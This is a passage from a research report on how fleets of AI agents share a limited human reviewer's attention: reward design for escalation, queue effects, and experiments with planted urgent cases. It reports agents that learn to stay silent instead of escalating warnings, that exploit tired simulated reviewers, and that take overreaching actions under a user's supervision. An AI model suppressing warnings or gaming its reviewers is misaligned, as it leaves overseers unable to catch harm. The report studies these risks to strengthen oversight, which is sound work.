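With a budget of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions as the untrained model, with no significant change in its score. With 0.75, it asked fewer questions than the untrained model and did clearly better. But part of the improvement is better programming, since models whose budget was too large to limit their questions also improved. With budgets of 0 and 0.25, the models did worse than the untrained model.

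For a fleet, the limit could apply to the reviewer's total minutes per shift, with the same penalty applied to all the agents. Limiting the average minutes used is not enough to prevent long queues, because they form well before the reviewer reaches full capacity. Trainers could instead limit the average wait or the share of urgent cases that miss their deadline, because the method works with any quantity they can measure.

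The penalty for asking also stops adapting when training ends. Rajput and Vogelstein applied it only during training, and afterwards the model kept asking as it had learned to. If a company then doubles the fleet, the old penalty is too low. The company could change the penalty later if the model received it as an input, as Berant and colleagues' model did.

### Training with a central view

A training program can use information about every agent's task and the whole queue, even if each agent will later see only its own work. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. A second model, the critic, learns to predict the fleet's result from this information, and the trainers use its predictions to score each agent's choices. The agents don't need the critic once they are at work.

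In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues used such a critic to approximate the difference reward. The critic compared the predicted result of an agent's action with the average across all the actions it could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. This method avoids rerunning the fleet, but the accuracy of the scores depends on the accuracy of the critic's predictions.

Central training improves an agent's general policy. An agent could learn, for example, that a question about chart style is rarely worth asking when the load is 0.9. It would still need to know the current load when deciding whether to ask. Coordinating particular cases also takes a message or a controller, because the agent couldn't otherwise know that another agent has just found a fraudulent payment.

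A fleet-wide reward is still needed when all 36 agents are copies of one model. If trainers score each copy only on its own task, training still favours escalating whenever that helps the copy. When agents come from several vendors, a vendor that trains its agents to escalate less pays for that training, but its competitors also benefit from the shorter queue.

### Learning agents that share a resource

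Experiments with simpler agents give some idea of what happens without a shared reward. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), agents learned to pick apples in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when more remain in a patch, and a patch with none left never recovers. Each agent learned separately and was rewarded only for its own apples.

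The researchers added agents one at a time. With two to four agents, the harvest held up in all five repetitions. With five to seven, it collapsed because the agents quickly ate everything. As with Hardin's herdsmen, each agent bore only a share of the damage it did, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

Willis and colleagues then had each agent keep part of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. In one seven-agent game, the total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. Sharing more brought no further improvement. An agent that keeps 29% still gives its own reward about 2.5 times the weight of any other agent's, so the group did well even though agents didn't weigh everyone's rewards equally.

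The same calculation applies to a queue. In the fleet of 36, the agent that is unsure about a file format gains an hour by asking, and the other 35 lose 4.5 hours in total. With this kind of sharing, the agent would choose not to ask only if it kept less than about 11% of its own reward.

The exact thresholds don't carry over. The agents were small networks that had to learn the game from scratch, whereas language models bring habits from earlier training. A queue also recovers when questions stop, unlike an empty patch. The danger of training in a small group probably does carry over. An agent that learns restraint in a group of four may lose it in a group of forty, so trainers should vary the size of the simulated fleet.

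### Agents that learn to stay silent

Any penalty for escalating can teach an agent never to escalate. On a task with four missing facts, the reward that Trinh and colleagues used adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final bonus for a useful question and subtracts 0.1 for a useless one. Asking therefore increases the expected reward if more than about 15% of questions are useful. Adding a fleet penalty of 0.2 per question would raise that threshold to 46%.

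On the software tasks, 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were useful. With a penalty for asking, a model at that level could increase its reward most easily by not asking at all. It would then get no answers, so it couldn't learn that asking can help, much as selective feedback leaves an overconfident system uncorrected. It therefore makes sense to teach agents to ask useful questions before phasing in the penalty.

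Training can also make an agent silent unintentionally. The model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained asked no questions on one task, and they think this was a by-product of a reward that penalises poor questions. Asking nothing was a good decision there, since all of GPT-5's questions on that task were unanswerable. In a log, though, this silence would look the same as a failure to notice a problem.

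A partial safeguard is to count the harm caused when an agent stays silent. Sun and colleagues' measure of user effort put a session in the worst category if the agent gave a wrong solution to a vague request without asking, because the user then has to find and fix the error. This helps with questions about the agent's own task. For warnings, the simulation must also include harm to other people's work, or the agent will gain nothing by reporting it.

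Even with the difference reward, a problem that several agents notice can go unreported. If ten copies of a model all report a fault, removing any one report only reduces the delay, so each copy receives a negative reward. Suppose one report is worth 1,000 minutes and each report causes 20 minutes of delay. Copies that can't communicate do best if each reports with a probability of about 35%, which leaves a 1.3% chance that none of them does. An inbox that merges duplicate reports would be safer, because every copy could then report the fault without adding much to the reviewer's work.

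### The habits of a simulated reviewer

Training takes thousands of conversations, so language models usually play the user, and agents may learn what works on those models rather than on people. In Trinh and colleagues' training, the simulated user supplied a fact if the question matched a prepared list and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. Rajput and Vogelstein's simulated user always gave the same answer to the same question about the same task. Real reviewers misunderstand questions, change their minds and volunteer information nobody asked for.

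Sun and colleagues tested their agent on 33 people with programming experience. Participants rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version, and found the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. But the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the untrained one, even though training had penalised them heavily. Some participants complained that questions were generic and that the agent went in circles when they didn't have the details. The researchers attribute part of this to the gap between simulated and real effort.

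Training agents to work in a fleet requires a harder simulation, in which the reviewer is sometimes busy, tired or wrong. If the simulated reviewer never tires, agents will learn to treat the fiftieth request like the first. But simulated fatigue could start the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, with agents learning to send risky requests late in the day. To avoid that, the reward should depend on whether the action was right, regardless of what the reviewer decided.

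### Training or an outside controller

An outside controller leaves the agents as they are and decides which of their escalations go through. Saketos and colleagues tested one that learned from reviewers' answers as they arrived, without retraining the language model. If one of two reviewers goes home at noon, a controller can respond within minutes. It can also enforce a limit on agents from any vendor, and its owner can check why it held a question back.

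Unlike a controller, training can get agents to send warnings they would otherwise not send, and can improve the questions they ask. When Rajput and Vogelstein compared cases in which the trained and untrained models had each asked exactly one question, the trained model passed 7.1 percentage points more of the tests. Better questions and better programming both contributed to the gain, and a limit on the number of questions would have produced neither.

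A controller with a wrong estimate of the reviewer's availability makes poor decisions until someone corrects the number. A model that has learned not to escalate is harder to fix because it needs retraining, and its owner may not notice the problem for months.

It is sensible to train agents to recognise useful questions and respond to a stated charge for asking them, and to have a controller set that charge from the current load. The controller should also enforce hard limits and exempt serious warnings. If one of two reviewers leaves at noon, for example, the controller raises the charge and the agents hold back their least valuable questions without retraining.

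## How to test a fleet's use of human attention

An agent's escalation rate doesn't show how many other agents share its reviewer, or whether they ask at different times or all at once. In the earlier example of a reviewer who handles 20 cases an hour, if each agent asks one question every two hours, answers take six minutes on average in a fleet of 20 agents and thirty minutes in a fleet of 36.

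Tests of how well a single agent asks questions have the same limitation. Trinh and colleagues score agents with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that target a missing fact) and recall (the share of missing facts the agent asks about). An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing facts has a precision of 8% and a recall of 80%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. The score penalises unnecessary questions, but the test uses one agent and a simulated person who never keeps it waiting, so the score would not change if 35 other agents needed the same person's attention.

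Fewer questions can also mean less protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved each action individually. Others first wrote rules, such as "never" for deleting things or "ask" for spending money. The rules cut the number of prompts from an average of 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

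### Measures for the whole fleet

The most important measure is the share of urgent cases missed, including those that no agent reported. Suppose 100 urgent cases arise. The agents escalate 80, and the reviewers open 60 of those in time and decide 45 correctly. The fleet has missed 55, but someone who checked only the reviewers' decisions would find 15 mistakes. Counting the losses at each step shows whether the agents, the queue or the review needs the most work.

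A test should report the slowest waits for urgent cases as well as the average. In the earlier triage example, when the reviewer answers in order of arrival, one in twenty cases waits more than 87 minutes, which is over three times the average. When urgent cases go first, one in twenty of them still waits more than about ten minutes. Urgent cases that never get an answer must count among the slowest, or a policy that drops them will appear fast.

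Reviewer minutes per harm prevented is the time reviewers spend, including time regaining context, divided by the harm they prevent compared with running the same tasks without them. Suppose one policy uses 240 minutes and prevents 15 equal losses, at 16 minutes each. A more cautious policy uses 400 minutes and prevents 20, at 20 minutes each. The first policy has the better ratio, but the second prevents five more losses for an extra 32 minutes each, which may well be worthwhile. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the share of urgent cases missed.

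The share of answers that changed an agent's action indicates how much of the reviewers' work had an effect. To measure it, each agent must record, before it asks, what it would do without an answer. A low share may mean that agents ask unnecessary questions, or that a tired reviewer approves everything. A high share isn't necessarily good, because some answers change a right decision into a wrong one.

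One way to test a policy is to combine its errors, delays and reviewer time into one total and calculate the percentage by which that total exceeds the lowest achievable one. Nobody can compute the lowest achievable total for a large fleet, but it can't be lower than the total if every agent had its own reviewer. In the earlier example of two agents with delay weights of 4 and 1, the weighted delay was 10 with separate reviewers and 12 with one shared reviewer. A policy with a weighted delay of 13 would be 8% worse than the best, but someone who knew only the 10 could conclude only that it was at most 30% worse.

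### An error curve for each level of load

Turan evaluates a guard with a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of actions the guard allows without asking a person, and risk is the error rate among those actions. The area under the curve summarises the guard's performance, and lower is better. The area was 0.373 when Claude Haiku scored the actions and 0.351 when the stronger Claude Sonnet did. The curve doesn't change with the reviewer's load because it leaves out every case the reviewer sees.

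A fleet needs a curve that shows how total errors, including reviewers' mistakes and agents' wrong guesses when nobody answers, change with the share of cases it automates. Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour and gets 5% of them wrong. The fleet automates its easiest cases and gets 2% of these wrong if it automates half of all cases, 5% at 70%, and 10% at 90%. When it automates only half, agents guess wrong on 30% of the cases that a reviewer should have answered but didn't.

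| Share handled automatically | Errors per 100 cases, with 24 cases an hour | Errors per 100 cases, with 60 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Automating half the cases is best at the lower load. At the higher load, automating half sends the reviewer 30 cases an hour, and a third of them go unanswered, so automating 70% is better. The fleet's owner would therefore choose the wrong setting for a busy day if they relied on a curve measured on a quiet day.

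The curve also depends on reviewers' accuracy, which may fall as their load rises. *READY or Not* (2026) recalculated 496 policies for deciding which of an agent's results to review. The average share that needed review was 38.9% when reviewers were always right and 76.3% when they were right 80% of the time. The paper assumed these accuracies, so the calculation shows how much a wrong assumption matters but not which accuracy is realistic.

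### What existing test designs can show

Researchers have mostly studied escalation in four ways, each of which leaves out part of the problem.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Small problems with a computed optimum | How far a policy falls short of the best | Whether the model's assumptions hold |
| Language-model agents with a scripted person | Whether agents can search, ask and use the answers | How people misread, delay or ignore questions |
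| Simulated reviewers who tire | How a policy performs under an assumed pattern of fatigue | How real reviewers tire |
| Real people with planted dangerous cases | How often people catch a known danger | How agents compete for attention, if each person supervises only one |

Researchers who have computed the optimum can check individual decisions as well as totals. In Wang, Liu and Wang's purchasing tests, when the reviewer was scarce and searches were expensive, each decision by the controller that ignored congestion added an average of 1.50 to the expected total, compared with 0.011 for their own policy. These figures are much less noisy than the totals, but they still depend on the model.

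Tests with real people can show that signs of careful review are misleading. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Many were active but ran only generic checks. A test that measured clicks, reading time or confidence could have rated poor oversight as good.

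Several studies involve people who supervise more than one agent or have other work at the same time. In Long, Shi and colleagues' *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 developers each ran several coding agents, with and without a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more tasks per minute but didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents. They didn't have to review the agents' code, so the faster pace doesn't show that they oversaw the agents well.

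*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, some of whom supervised an AI system's chats alongside their own. Customers gave lower ratings to the kinds of chat that the AI could take on, but workers switched away less often from the chats that only people could handle. A new escalation policy may help or harm reviewers' other work, so a test should measure that work too.

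Neither study planted urgent cases, so we don't know how many the reviewers missed. Naturally occurring errors are a weaker substitute, because researchers can count only those that somebody eventually finds. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that one person working with several agents detected 12% to 26% of the known errors from one group of the agents, depending on the experiment.

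No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine many agents, real reviewers and planted urgent cases. A study needs all three to measure directly how often one agent's routine questions cause a reviewer to miss another agent's emergency. Older research on robot operators or corporate security teams may come closer.

### A test with many agents and real reviewers

The test could run in a copy of a company's accounting systems, so planted emergencies can't move real money. Fleets of 18 or 36 agents would work through fixed lists of tasks for eight hours, with one reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour. For every nine agents, the experimenters would plant one urgent situation, such as a supplier's bank details changing just before a transfer. That makes two per shift in the small fleet and four in the large one.

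Planting the situations in the tasks rather than directly in the queue also tests whether agents notice them and whether the escalation policy lets them through. The tasks should include an equal number of harmless situations that look just as alarming, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The reviewer is present either all day or in alternate hours. On half the days, a shared password expires at eleven and every agent asks for a new one. The experimenters compare a fixed escalation threshold with one that falls as the queue grows. Two fleet sizes, two levels of availability, days with and without a surge, and two policies make 16 combinations. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing human-driven, fully automated and selective workflows, so the test should also include runs in which agents escalate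 everything and runs in which they escalate nothing.

Only the policy should differ in each comparison. Wang, Liu and Wang gave every policy the same documents, search results and periods of reviewer availability. A real reviewer would remember tasks from the first policy's test, so each person needs two equally difficult sets of tasks, one for each policy. Half the reviewers should start with each policy, and each set should be used equally often with each policy. Long and colleagues did this with two coding projects.

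The whole fleet has to follow the same policy during a shift. Suppose half of the 36 agents switched to a policy that halved their questions. The reviewer would receive 13.5 questions an hour instead of 18, and every agent would wait about nine minutes instead of thirty. Comparing the two halves would show no difference in waiting time, although the new policy had greatly reduced it for both. The usual solution is a switchback experiment, which alternates the policy for the entire system. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) shows that using a model of the queue can make the estimates from these experiments materially more accurate than the standard analysis does. Each shift should start with an empty queue so that the backlog from one policy doesn't affect the results of the other.

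### How many planted cases the test needs

To estimate a catch rate p within a given margin, with 95% confidence, the number of independent planted cases is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

The 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's trial gives a reasonable starting value. For a margin of five percentage points,

n = 3.84 × 0.136 × 0.864 / 0.05² ≈ 181.

If the true rate is near 50%, the same margin requires 385 cases. Even at 181 each, the 16 combinations would need about 2,900 planted cases. A more practical approach is to run every combination with a scripted reviewer first, then use real people where the two policies differ most. Because a scripted reviewer doesn't tire, the experimenters should also test people in at least one combination where fatigue seems likely.

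Suppose they choose the fleet of 36 on a day with a surge. Each reviewer then gets four planted cases per shift, and the results aren't fully independent, because a careless reviewer tends to miss several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) has the same problem. Its 80 reviewers made 12 decisions each, and those 960 decisions contain less information than one decision from each of 960 people.

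The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of planted cases per reviewer and ρ is the correlation among one reviewer's results. If m is 4 and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, so the test needs 236 planted cases per policy. That takes 59 reviewers who each work one shift under each policy, or 944 hours.

This test could detect only large differences. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 23.6% requires about 234 independent cases per policy. Detecting a five-point rise with the same probability requires about 845 per policy. Estimates of the longest waiting times are even less certain, because the slowest 5% of 236 cases is only about 12 cases.

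### Disagreement about what is urgent

The results also depend on which cases count as urgent. Turan simulated three reviewers. Agreement about risk was 0.71 between the cautious and strict-compliance reviewers but only 0.42 between the cautious and pragmatic reviewers. Real managers may disagree as much about whether a late payment is an emergency.

Before the test, three people who know the business could each estimate what every planted situation would cost if nobody answered within half an hour. They should have all the facts and plenty of time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends establishing the right answers for past cases this way, then checking how many of those cases reviewers get right under a normal workload.

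The experimenters can keep the situations the three people disagree about and score both policies three times, once with each person's labels. If the same policy wins all three times, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Dropping the disputed situations would leave only obvious emergencies and make the catch rate look too good.

### Reviewers who expect planted cases

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they spot a fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this measures screeners' performance but also gives them feedback and makes threats more common. Both may improve the performance being measured.

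*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates whether probe trials help people find rare targets, and whether any benefit comes from the feedback or from targets seeming more frequent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led to more false alarms.

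If a company intends to plant cases permanently, the extra alertness is welcome. If it wants to know how reviewers perform without planted cases, it should plant them about as often as real ones occur and give feedback only after the last shift. It can also compare reviewers' speed and refusal rate with records from before it announced the test. If reviewers read more slowly and refuse more harmless requests than before, the test has probably changed their behaviour.

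### The attention that testing uses

Planted test cases delay real ones in a live fleet. If a reviewer already receives 18 cases an hour, adding four planted cases per shift raises the average time to an answer from 30 minutes to 40. If each minute of review is priced by the waiting it adds, as in the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, testing costs the most when reviewers are busiest, which is also when the results are most informative.

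If the aim is to catch more dangers, having a second person check some decisions may be a better use of attention than planting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. But a company can't learn from a second reading how many dangers both readers missed, so if it needs that number, it still has to plant cases.

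In a live fleet, the company could plant one case per reviewer per shift and postpone a low-priority question to make room for it. With one reviewer, planting 181 cases would take about nine months, and the company may have changed its agents by then. Ten reviewers could finish in about four weeks.
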